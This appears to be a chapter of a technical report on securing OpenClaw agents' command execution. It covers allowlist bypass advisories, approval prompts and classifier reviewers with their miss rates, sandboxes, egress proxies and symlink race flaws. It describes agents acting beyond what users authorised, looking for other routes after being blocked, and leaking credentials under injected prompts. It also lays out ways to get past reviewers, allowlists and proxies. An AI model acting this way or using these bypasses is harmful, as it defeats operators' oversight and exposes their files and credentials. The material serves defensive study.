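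Expanding abbreviated options requires someone to maintain a table of each program's options. OpenClaw expands them only for its safe utilities, which by default are `cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`. These may read only piped text (standard input) and must come from `/bin` or `/usr/bin` unless the operator trusts other folders. On a Mac, tools installed through the package manager Homebrew fail that test until someone adds their folder. When checking these commands, OpenClaw does not test whether a file exists, because an agent could then learn from the pattern of refusals which files are on the machine.

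Even this small group needed corrections. OSV's *OpenClaw safeBins stdin-only bypass via sort output and recursive grep flags* (2026) showed that `sort` had an option to write its output to a file and `grep` had options to search folders. Neither is now on the default list. In the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*, an operator could still add `jq`, a tool for processing structured data, though OpenClaw blocked one feature that exposed environment variables. By November it refused to treat `jq`, `awk` or `sed`, which each include a small programming language, as safe utilities because it could not confirm that they would work only on standard input. Operators who need them have to write an ordinary allowlist entry or accept prompts.

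Interpreters such as Python also accept code written directly into the command. With the `strictInlineEval` setting on, OpenClaw requires approval for this inline code even when the interpreter is on the allowlist. This slows work, since agents often use a line or two of Python for small calculations. The documentation rightly calls the setting defence in depth, because it covers only one way to give an interpreter code. If the operator has listed `python3` without restricting its arguments, an agent that can write files can save the same lines as a script and run that.

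The last defence is to avoid the shell. The runtime gives the operating system a program and a list of separate arguments, and nothing splits or expands them. OpenClaw's maintainers did this in one of their routines, which had built a shell command to store a login token in the Mac's keychain. According to GitLab's list, the repaired routine calls the keychain program directly and passes the token as a literal argument. Avoiding the shell is harder for an agent, because pipes, wildcards, redirection and chained commands are all shell features. The runtime would have to provide them some other way, or the agent would have to do the work in several steps.

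### Would interpreting the command's meaning be enough?

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that longer lists of forbidden text won't solve the problem. They propose semantic interpretation, which means checking each command as the shell will interpret it. Their proposed steps are refusing line continuations, unwrapping programs like BusyBox, and expanding abbreviated options. As an alternative, they suggest running allowlisted commands without a shell.

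The three steps closely match the repairs OpenClaw had made in February, so what happened afterwards is a fair test of them. The same kinds of error kept recurring, including the missing wrapper reported in March, the heredoc flaw fixed in April, and the later errors on nodes and in PowerShell. The long run of advisories partly reflects how closely researchers were looking, and it is weak evidence of how often anyone attacked these flaws.

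A checker that parsed shell commands the way the shell does would have found the expansion inside a heredoc. But it would need a separate model for each shell, and it couldn't predict every expansion from the command alone. For example, `*.csv` expands to whichever matching files are in the folder when the command runs, and those can change after the check. Making the shell treat the argument as literal text removes the need to predict expansions.

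Running without a shell has the same advantage, but it only prevents flaws that depend on the shell. It would have prevented the line-continuation flaw and CVE-2026-44115. Two of the three February flaws would have remained, because BusyBox and `sort` interpret their own arguments. BusyBox would still choose a tool by its first argument, and `sort` would still accept a shortened option. Structured arguments are still the better starting point for an allowlist, provided that OpenClaw also restricts which arguments each program may receive.

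### Programs that run other code

A checker can also parse a command correctly and still permit something harmful. The cautious configuration described earlier listed the full path of `git` but didn't restrict its arguments, so it permits both `git status` and `git clean`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking. An operator who anticipates this can add an argument pattern to the allowlist entry that permits the first command but not the second.

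Matching a command's arguments against a pattern cannot establish what a build tool will run. The command `make test` runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "test". Somebody can edit the Makefile without changing the command, and the author of a downloaded project, or an agent following an injected instruction, may have written the file. A checker would also have to examine the Makefile, the scripts it calls, the libraries those scripts load and anything they download while running.

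Command checking also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. A checker can still be safe if it refuses every program it can't judge, but for a general-purpose language such as Python, that means refusing a lot of harmless code.

OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge in their May 2026 documentation that approvals "do not semantically model every runtime/interpreter loader path". A loader path is any way a program loads further code. Even a shell told only to print a word may first run the user's startup files. For this reason, when OpenClaw is in `auto` mode and can bind a login-shell command, it sends the command to a person for review instead of the reviewing model.

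The same limit explains why OpenClaw refuses to run many package scripts under an approval "instead of claiming semantic coverage it does not have", as its documentation puts it. The only alternatives the documentation offers are a sandbox, a separate host, an allowlist entry or the `full` setting. This is awkward because an operator without a sandbox or a second machine can't approve such a script for a single run after reading it, but can permit every future run in advance.

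An allowlist is most reliable for programs that do one narrow thing, and when it also restricts their arguments. Interpreters and build tools need limits that the operating system enforces while they run. Those limits can stop a script from deleting a folder, regardless of how the command that started it was written.

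## Approval by a person or by a second model

When a checker can't judge a command, the runtime can refuse it or pass the decision to a person or a reviewing model, as OpenClaw does in its `ask` and `auto` modes. The reviewer's decision depends on what the runtime shows them.

### What a person needs to see

Suppose the agent asks to run `python3 report.py` on the Mac. To judge the request, the operator needs to know:

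- the resolved command: which program file `python3` refers to, and the arguments it will receive
- the location: which machine and folder the command runs in, and whether a sandbox confines it
- the origin: whether the operator's own request led to the command, or something the agent read along the way
- the likely effect: what the script will change, delete or send, and whether anyone can undo it.

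OpenClaw's approval dialog of April 2026 covered most of the first two points. Its documented fields did not include the text that led to the request or a description of the effect.

Other products have the same gap. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that an uninformative prompt contributed to the harm in 31 of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

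The origin matters because a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

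Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were harmful. With a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Showing the exact arguments reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt linked the same facts from the log into one statement of the consequence, and participants approved 24.2% of the harmful requests.

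Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of the final rearrangement is uncertain, since the estimated range includes zero. Participants took about twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the simplest (a median of 33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer harmless requests. With the fullest prompt, they still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half the requests in the test were harmful, and an operator who sees one harmful command among hundreds has less reason to look closely.

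Approving from a chat app makes careful checking harder. OpenClaw can forward approval prompts to services such as Slack, Discord and Telegram. In July 2026, according to OpenClaw, an operator on the messaging service Matrix could answer with an emoji reaction, and "allow always" took one tap, the same as "allow once". Only web prompts could highlight the parts of a command, and this was off by default. Someone answering on a phone usually can't open `report.py` or look through the folder. Chat approval therefore works best for commands the operator is already expecting.

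### How often people approve

Most of the usage figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%. High rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

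The same August article describes a controlled study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. The decline over a session is better evidence of fatigue than the low overall rate, though boredom with an artificial task may explain part of it.

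People also avoid prompts by granting permanent permission. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that products should not treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish.

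One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing removed 84% of permission prompts in the company's internal use, because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval policies in a simulation that assumed each prompt makes the next approval more likely. In the simulation, reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered.

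### How automatic review works

In automatic review, a second model allows an action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Anthropic made automatic review the default for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 on every plan.

Anthropic's March account describes the procedure:

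1. Read-only tools, commands covered by narrow allow rules, and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into categories, gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on everything else. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
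4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in a person. If the session has no way to ask one, it ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Injected text on a web page therefore doesn't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. However, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't check whether the number came from a real query or the agent made it up. A separate probe scans tool output for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the output.

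Codex reviews a smaller share of actions because its Auto-review feature, which OpenClaw's maintainers call Guardian, runs only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask a person about the other three. In manual mode, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

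When OpenClaw runs OpenAI's models through Codex, Guardian checks individual actions. The reviewer in OpenClaw's own `auto` mode is a different program, so Guardian's error rates don't apply to it.

In *ClawKeeper*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a third arrangement for OpenClaw, in which a separate "watcher" agent can halt an action or require a person to confirm it. They argue that a watcher outside a manipulated agent's own environment would be harder for that agent to disable. The watcher still depends on skills and plugins inside OpenClaw for information about what is happening.

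### How often reviewers make mistakes

A false positive is an acceptable action the reviewer blocks, and a miss is a harmful action the reviewer allows. The figures below come from the vendors, except the one from Ji and colleagues.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not.

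| Reviewer and source | Test | Sample | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic, March 2026 | Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic, March 2026 | Real actions beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% | – |
| Claude Code, Anthropic, March 2026 | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code, Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Ambiguous tasks | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
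| Codex, Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Requests that users had approved | Not given | – | 0.9% |
| Codex, Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | Not given | 9.7% | – |
| Codex, Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | Not given | 0.7% | – |
| Claude Code, Anthropic, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | – |

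The miss rate for Claude Code ranges from 5.7% to 81.0%, so it depends heavily on the test. The 81.0% is partly due to actions that never reached the classifier. In 36.8% of the cases, the agent edited files in the project folder, which Claude Code allows without review. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions among the 160 it checked. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so their figure doesn't estimate everyday performance.

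The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's explanation is that the classifier usually recognised the danger but took a loosely related remark by the user as permission, which fits the results on ambiguous tasks. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

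Anthropic hardened the classifier after tests by the safety company Apollo Research, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against them with the permission checks switched off. The test is therefore weak evidence about the classifier, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks.

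### How misses add up

Even a low miss rate matters if harmful actions keep arriving. If a reviewer misses each harmful attempt with probability m, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − m)^n.

The table is only an illustration. The 1% rate is hypothetical, and the other two rates come from Anthropic's tests. Only harmful attempts count towards n.

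| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 7% | 7% | 30% | 52% | 97% |
| 17% | 17% | 61% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

Stopping the agent after repeated blocks helps by limiting the number of attempts. But at a 17% miss rate, the chance that at least one of the first three attempts gets through is 43%.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from a refusal can make the next attempt more likely to succeed, so m rises as the attack continues. An agent can have a similar effect without an attacker, because it looks for another route after a refusal. Dependence between attempts can also reduce the risk, because a reviewer that reliably recognises one kind of attack will probably stop repeated copies of it.

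Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports results from a benchmark of the agent's own resistance to prompt injection. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula gives about 9.5%, which is too high here, although the comparison is rough because the 0.1% is rounded. The single-attempt rate is still a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, because the success rate after 100 attempts was roughly 50 to 60 times higher.

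### What a reviewer can and cannot protect against

The case for automatic review is strongest for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting more than the user asked it to. A wrongly blocked action usually leads to just one retry, and the reviewing model doesn't tire. In the tester study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

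Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm as serious as damage to a production system that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so differences in the work may explain part of the gap.

Neither comparison shows that automatic review is better than careful human review. Anthropic advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode for such changes and verifies each tool call by hand. Automatic review is a clear improvement for an OpenClaw operator who would otherwise run everything under `full`, but an operator who already reads every command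 carefully could lose some protection by switching to it.

Deliberate attacks are harder for a reviewer to handle. It has to infer what the user wanted, and misleading material can lead it to the same wrong conclusion as the agent. Removing web pages and tool output from its view reduces this risk, but the reviewer still has to interpret the conversation. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside researcher successfully attacked auto mode in August 2026, in tests of only five runs each.

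In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer comparing the action with the user's request would have found a match, because the employee had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

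## Sandboxes for the commands an agent runs

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, whatever its text looks like and whoever approved it. It has to control six things:

- files: which folders a command can read and which it can change
- processes: whether it can see, stop or interfere with other programs
- system calls: the requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, start a process or use the network
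- network destinations: which machines it can contact
- credentials: the keys and login tokens it can use
- resources: how much memory, processor time and disk space it can take.

A gap in one area can undo a restriction in another. Suppose a sandbox hides the file containing the SSH key that the operator uses to log in to remote servers. Many machines also run a helper program that keeps the unlocked key in memory and signs logins on request. If a command can still contact that helper, it can log in without reading the file.

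### Restrictions in the operating system

The built-in sandbox on macOS is Seatbelt. The runtime starts a command with a profile, a set of rules about files, network connections and other operations, and the kernel enforces those rules as the command runs. Every program the command starts inherits the profile, so Seatbelt can contain `make test` even though nobody can tell from the command what the Makefile will run.

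Linux has several narrower mechanisms, and sandboxes often combine them:

- **bubblewrap** gives a command its own view of the machine. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that can give a process a private set of folders, processes or network connections. A folder that bubblewrap leaves out does not exist for the command. In a new network namespace, the command has only a private loopback address and no route to the internet.
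- **Landlock** lets a process give up file access before it runs anything else. The process lists the folders it still needs, and neither it nor its children can regain the rest. Newer kernels also let it restrict network ports, but not particular websites.
- **seccomp** filters system calls. It can refuse the call that opens a network connection. But it sees only the call's number and raw arguments, so it can't tell which file a program wants to open or which site it wants to reach.

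These mechanisms all rely on the host's kernel, so a command that exploits a kernel bug may get past all of them. They can also conflict with other protections. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, as of version 2026.6.9, Codex's `workspace-write` mode can fail on Ubuntu because it uses bubblewrap, which needs namespaces that Ubuntu may not let ordinary accounts create. OpenClaw recommends allowing them only for the OpenClaw service. Lifting the restriction for the whole machine also works, but it removes a protection from every other program.

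### Containers and virtual machines

A container combines namespaces with a separate set of system files, called an image, and usually with limits on memory and processor use. It still shares the host's kernel. How well it isolates a command depends on the options used to start it in Docker or another container program. For example, a bind mount makes a host folder visible inside the container. Host networking lets the container use the host's network directly and reach services that listen only on loopback, such as the gateway.

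A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. To break out, a command has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, or misuse something the operator has shared with the machine. Docker (2026) offers small virtual machines called Docker Sandboxes for running OpenClaw and other agents. This comes from the vendor's own product description, not from an escape test.

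| Kind of sandbox | What is separate | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Permissions and, with bubblewrap, the view of files and network | Kernel, installed programs, permitted folders |
| Container | System files, process list, usually the network | Kernel, mounted folders |
| Virtual machine | Kernel and operating system | Hypervisor, hardware, shared folders |
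| Another physical machine | Everything on the machine | Files copied to it, network access between the two |

A stronger kind of sandbox doesn't make up for permissive settings. A virtual machine with the operator's home folder mounted and open internet access can leak those files as easily as a container with the same settings.

### Controlling where data can go

Network egress control limits the outside destinations a program can contact. The simplest rule is to block all network access, which suits a script that summarises local files. But an agent that installs packages or fetches code needs some connections, so the operator must either open the network completely or allow only a list of destinations.

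An ordinary firewall works with numerical addresses, and unrelated websites often share one address. A proxy, a program that relays connections, can check the website's name instead. For the check to hold, the sandbox must have no other way out:

1. The sandbox blocks all direct connections from the command.
2. The command asks the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, for a connection to a named site.
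3. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist and makes the connection, refuses it or asks someone.

The proxy also has to look up the site's address itself. If a command can make its own DNS lookups, it can put a secret in the domain names it looks up, and an attacker who runs the DNS server for those domains can read it.

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for version 2.0, describe an optional traffic allowlist on a proxy that handles credentials for commands on the gateway machine. The proxy protects credentials only for programs that follow their proxy settings, and raw network connections and containers bypass that protection. A program can ignore the proxy if direct connections still work, so an operator can't rely on this allowlist to confine a hostile command.

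### How OpenClaw arranges it

OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes three separate controls. The sandbox determines where tools run, tool policy determines which tools the agent has, and elevated mode lets commands, but not other tools, run outside an ordinary sandbox. If tool policy denies a tool, turning on the sandbox doesn't restore it.

In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* described the sandbox as optional and off by default, and it remained so in version 2026.6.9. When the sandbox is on, OpenClaw uses it to run commands and the tools that read, write and edit files and manage running processes. A browser can run in a separate container. The gateway stays on the host.

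The operator chooses which sessions to sandbox. The `all` setting covers every session, while `non-main` leaves the operator's main conversation on the host and sandboxes the others, such as group chats. `non-main` is a sensible way to contain other people's messages, but it doesn't contain prompt injection from content the agent reads in the main conversation. If the operator asks the agent there to read a web page, hidden text on the page could make the agent run commands on the host.

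By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container, so files that a command leaves there during one group chat may be available in another. Setting the scope to `session` gives each conversation its own container.

Docker provides the sandbox unless the operator chooses another backend, such as a remote machine reached over SSH. According to OpenClaw, the default container has no network access, a read-only system folder and an account without administrator rights. It also lacks the special privileges, called capabilities, that Linux can grant to a process. According to the May documentation, commands in the sandbox don't inherit the gateway's environment variables, where many installations keep keys. They also use a separate workspace unless the operator shares the agent's real one, with read-only or write access.

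These are good sandbox defaults, but some ordinary tasks give operators a reason to loosen them. Installing a package inside the container requires network access, a writable system folder and the root account. It is safer to build an image with the package already installed and keep the restrictions for the agent's own commands.

The no-network rule applies only to the container. The runtime fetches web pages in its own process, and the sandboxed browser has its own network. A command in the container can't upload a file, but it can print the file's contents, which are returned to the model. The model could then put the text into a web address and use another tool to fetch that address. An operator who wants to stop data leaving has to restrict those tools as well.

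The whole gateway can also run in Docker, though OpenClaw's *Docker* says that the command sandbox doesn't require this. If the gateway is in a container and the command sandbox is off, the agent's commands run in the same container, which also holds the gateway's configuration and credentials. If the sandbox is on, the gateway needs access to Docker's control socket to start more containers. A program that can give Docker arbitrary instructions through that socket can usually start a container with the host's entire disk mounted.

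### Why `auto` falls back and `sandbox` refuses

The default `host` setting, `auto`, falls back to the gateway machine because a fresh installation has no sandbox. Without the fallback, the command tool would fail until the operator set up a sandbox.

OpenClaw treats an explicit `sandbox` setting as a requirement and returns an error if no sandbox is available. Version 2026.6.9 also stops if the default image is missing, and gives instructions for building it instead of substituting a plain one.

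The fallback is convenient, but it can leave an operator wrongly believing that a sandbox is active. OpenClaw's security audit checks for operators assuming that `auto` always means a sandbox, and for Docker sandbox settings filled in while sandbox mode is still off. Anyone who depends on the sandbox should set `host` to `sandbox`, because a broken installation then produces a visible error. It also makes sense to disable elevated mode, as OpenClaw's hardened baseline does.

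### What version 2.0 changed

According to the 2.0 release notes, OpenClaw now prepares code that outside contributors control in a designated sandbox for untrusted code. It also no longer runs a repository's Git hooks in the working copies it manages. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as after checking out files. Projects that relied on these hooks now need an administrator to run a separate setup script.

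Guests on a shared gateway can also have stronger separation. If a guest's role requires a sandbox, each authenticated guest's new sessions get their own sandbox, and guests can share a workspace only with read-only access. Child sessions that a guest's session creates don't get the same separation.

The notes also include the line "direct execution remains the default", which follows a description of optional containers for worker sessions on other machines. It therefore isn't good evidence for the claim in some press reports that the sandbox for contributors' code is off by default.

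### Docker settings that removed the isolation

Suwansathit and colleagues assigned 39 of the 470 advisories they studied to the container boundary, including two critical and 14 high-severity advisories. They found that Docker received settings such as mounts, network modes and security profiles from the agent's tool calls. OpenClaw itself did not enforce isolation, so the strength of a container depended on those settings.

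According to GitLab's advisory list, the resulting flaw let someone able to inject configuration add bind mounts, host networking or an "unconfined" profile, which removes the usual limits on system calls or other operations. The command would still run in a container, but it could read the host's data or escape. An operator who checked only that a container was running would not have noticed the problem.

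OpenClaw now checks these settings before it starts a container. By May 2026 it rejected host networking and refused to mount Docker's control socket, system folders such as `/etc` and `/proc`, and common credential folders, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. According to OpenClaw, since version 2026.2.24 it has also blocked containers by default from joining another container's network, because a sandbox without network access could gain it that way.

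A symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another location) can give a forbidden folder a harmless name, so OpenClaw checks each mount's path twice. It first normalizes the path as text and compares it with the rules. Then it follows any links in the part of the path that already exists and compares the resulting path with the rules. A mount that appears to be inside the workspace but leads to a system folder fails the second check.

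A list of forbidden folders can cover only places that the maintainers thought of, so it won't protect a passwords file in an ordinary documents folder. OpenClaw's separate list of allowed source folders protects better, but an operator can override it with a setting whose name begins with `dangerously`. The security audit reports such settings when someone turns them on.

### When a path changes after the check

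File sandboxes can have the same time-of-check to time-of-use error as approvals, with far less time between the two steps. A typical case goes like this:

1. A program in the sandbox asks to write to `out/notes.txt`.
2. The sandbox's file service checks that `out` is inside the workspace.
3. The program replaces `out` with a symbolic link to a folder elsewhere on the host.
4. The service writes the file. The operating system follows the link, and the text ends up outside the workspace.

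The program has to make the switch in the brief interval between steps 2 and 4, but it can keep trying.

Two flaws of this kind affected OpenClaw's backend for OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. CVE-2026-44112 allowed writes outside the intended folder, and CVE-2026-44113 allowed reads outside it. According to Cyera, as reported by The Hacker News, an attacker could use the write flaw to change configuration and plant a backdoor, and the read flaw to read system files and credentials. The Hacker News lists two severity scores for the write flaw, 9.6 and 6.3 out of 10, which differ too much for either to be a good guide by itself.

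In the attack that Cyera described, the attacker first had to run code inside the OpenShell sandbox, for example through prompt injection or a malicious plugin. A sandbox exists to contain such code, so this requirement does not make the flaws much less serious. The two flaws were part of a longer attack chain, and version 2026.4.22 fixed both.

The reliable fix for this error is to check and use the same object. A program can open the approved folder once, keep the operating system's reference to it, and perform the operation relative to that reference while refusing links that lead outside the folder. Renaming or replacing the folder afterwards doesn't redirect the operation. Checking the path a second time only shortens the interval in which it can be changed before use.

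Version 2.0 includes another fix for races in OpenShell workspaces and catches more attempts to escape through links in parent folders. But according to its release notes, OpenClaw still checks for links in a separate step before the file operation, so a path can change in between. It is safer to keep sensitive files off the machine that hosts the sandbox, or at least out of reach of the account that performs the file operations.

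### Defaults in other runtimes

A Codex session in OpenClaw's `auto` mode can typically write only to the workspace. If OpenClaw's own sandbox is also active, version 2026.6.9 turns off Codex's built-in code mode, the operator's own tool servers and some plugins for that turn. These features run from a process on the gateway's host, so leaving them on would let the agent bypass the container.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It asks for approval the first time a command needs a new network domain. In auto mode, Claude instead lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. This interrupts the user less, but unlike a fixed list of destinations, it makes the network limit depend partly on a model's judgement, so the error rates in the previous section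 are relevant here too.

Users can also choose whether sandboxed commands run without prompts or with the usual ones. Anthropic describes a newer setting that turns off file isolation but keeps the network controls. This could suit someone whose build tools write to many parts of the disk, although a destructive command would then have the same access. Write restrictions alone don't stop a command from reading a key stored elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic's August 2026 notes mention an option to mask credential files inside the sandbox.

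An OpenClaw operator using OpenShell has to choose how files move between the host and the sandbox. In the default `mirror` mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies the result back afterwards. In `remote` mode, it copies the files in once and leaves later changes in the sandbox. `mirror` is easier for someone who edits the same files on the host, but it adds copying to every command and brings anything harmful the command wrote back to the host.

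OpenClaw's Docker sandboxes have no network access by default, but Docker settings do not carry over to OpenShell, which has its own network rules. An operator who switches to OpenShell therefore needs to check whether its rules also block network access.

### One unwanted command in three places

Suppose hidden text on a web page leads the agent to run a command that reads two files and uploads them to an attacker's server. The files are the SSH key in the operator's home folder and `customers.csv` in the project the agent is working on.

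Under OpenClaw's default exec policy, the command runs on the host with the operator's access to both files. The policy doesn't limit the command's network connections, so both files leave the machine.

In a container with open network access, the mounted folders determine which of the operator's files a command can read and upload. Suppose the operator has mounted the project folder, which the agent needs, but not the home folder. A malicious command can't reach the SSH key in the home folder, but it can upload `customers.csv` from the project folder.

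The third environment has the same files but sends all traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to a package registry and a code-hosting site. The command still reads `customers.csv`, but the proxy blocks the connection to the attacker's server.

| Environment | SSH key | `customers.csv` |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Uploaded | Uploaded |
| Container with open network | Not available | Uploaded |
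| Sandbox with destination allowlist | Not available | Read, but upload blocked |
| Same sandbox, upload to an attacker's account on a permitted site | Not available | Uploaded |

In the last row, the attacker has opened an account on the code-hosting site and supplied a token for it along with the instructions. The proxy allows the connection because the site's name is permitted. Blocking the upload would require a rule about which account or operation the command may use, and a proxy can normally apply such a rule only if it can decrypt the traffic. OpenClaw's default container would have stopped both uploads because it has no network access, but that would also have prevented the agent from fetching packages or code from inside it.

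### Misuse of permitted access

A sandbox can't distinguish a wanted use of a permission from an unwanted one. If the agent may write to the project folder, an injected command can delete everything in it. A read-only mount prevents this but also stops the agent from editing the project. Backups are a better safeguard when the agent needs to write.

A sandboxed command can also change files that later cause harm outside the sandbox. For example, a command confined to the project may add a line to the Makefile. When the operator later runs `make test` in an ordinary terminal, that line runs with the operator's full access. Git hooks can create the same problem, which is one reason to stop them running automatically. The operator needs to review changes to scripts and build files before using them outside the sandbox, and can run the project's tests inside it.

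The same limit applies to accounts and services. If a command has a token that can delete a cloud database, it can delete the database even from inside a virtual machine. Docker's sandbox keeps model providers' API keys in the network proxy, which adds them to outgoing requests. The agent never sees the keys, so it can't copy them, but it can still make any request that the proxy allows with them.

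A plugin avoids the command sandbox altogether, because it runs inside the gateway process.

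## How skills and plugins are loaded, and what they may then do

OpenClaw loads a plugin's code into the gateway process. The model reads a skill's instructions from a file called `SKILL.md`, and the skill's scripts normally run only if the model issues a command that starts them. A plugin can also include skills, so an operator who installs one for a single feature may also be adding text that the model reads.

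Both start as files on disk and gain authority in steps.

| Step | What a skill gains | What a plugin gains |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A folder on disk | A folder on disk |
| Dependency installation | Programs its author chose, installed on the host | Code libraries its author chose |
| Selection | A place in the list of skills the model sees | A place in the gateway's inventory |
| First use | Influence over the model, and any commands the exec policy permits | Whatever the gateway process can do |
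| Later change | New text, usually from the next turn | New code after a reload or restart |

### How a skill reaches the model

According to the April 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Skills*, installing a skill from ClawHub puts its folder under the current directory or, failing that, in the agent's workspace. OpenClaw also has bundled skills, which come with the program, and managed skills, which all agents on the machine share. If skills have the same name, the workspace copy overrides the managed copy, which overrides the bundled one. Later versions add two locations that rank between workspace and managed skills. Any extra folders the operator configures have the lowest precedence.

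Skills in the workspace have the highest precedence, so an operator can correct a bundled skill without touching the original. But if a skill downloaded into the workspace has the same name as a bundled skill, the model gets the downloaded version. The `allowBundled` setting doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the bundled copies.

OpenClaw then checks whether the skill is eligible. The skill's metadata can require a particular operating system, program, environment variable or configuration setting. The skill's author writes this metadata, and a skill without metadata is eligible unless the operator has disabled it. These checks show whether a skill is likely to work, but not whether it is safe.

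An operator can restrict skills with an allowlist for each agent. According to OpenClaw's *skills config*, skills are unrestricted by default, an agent's own list replaces the shared one, and an empty list hides every skill. The list contains only names, so it doesn't control which copy of a skill the agent gets.

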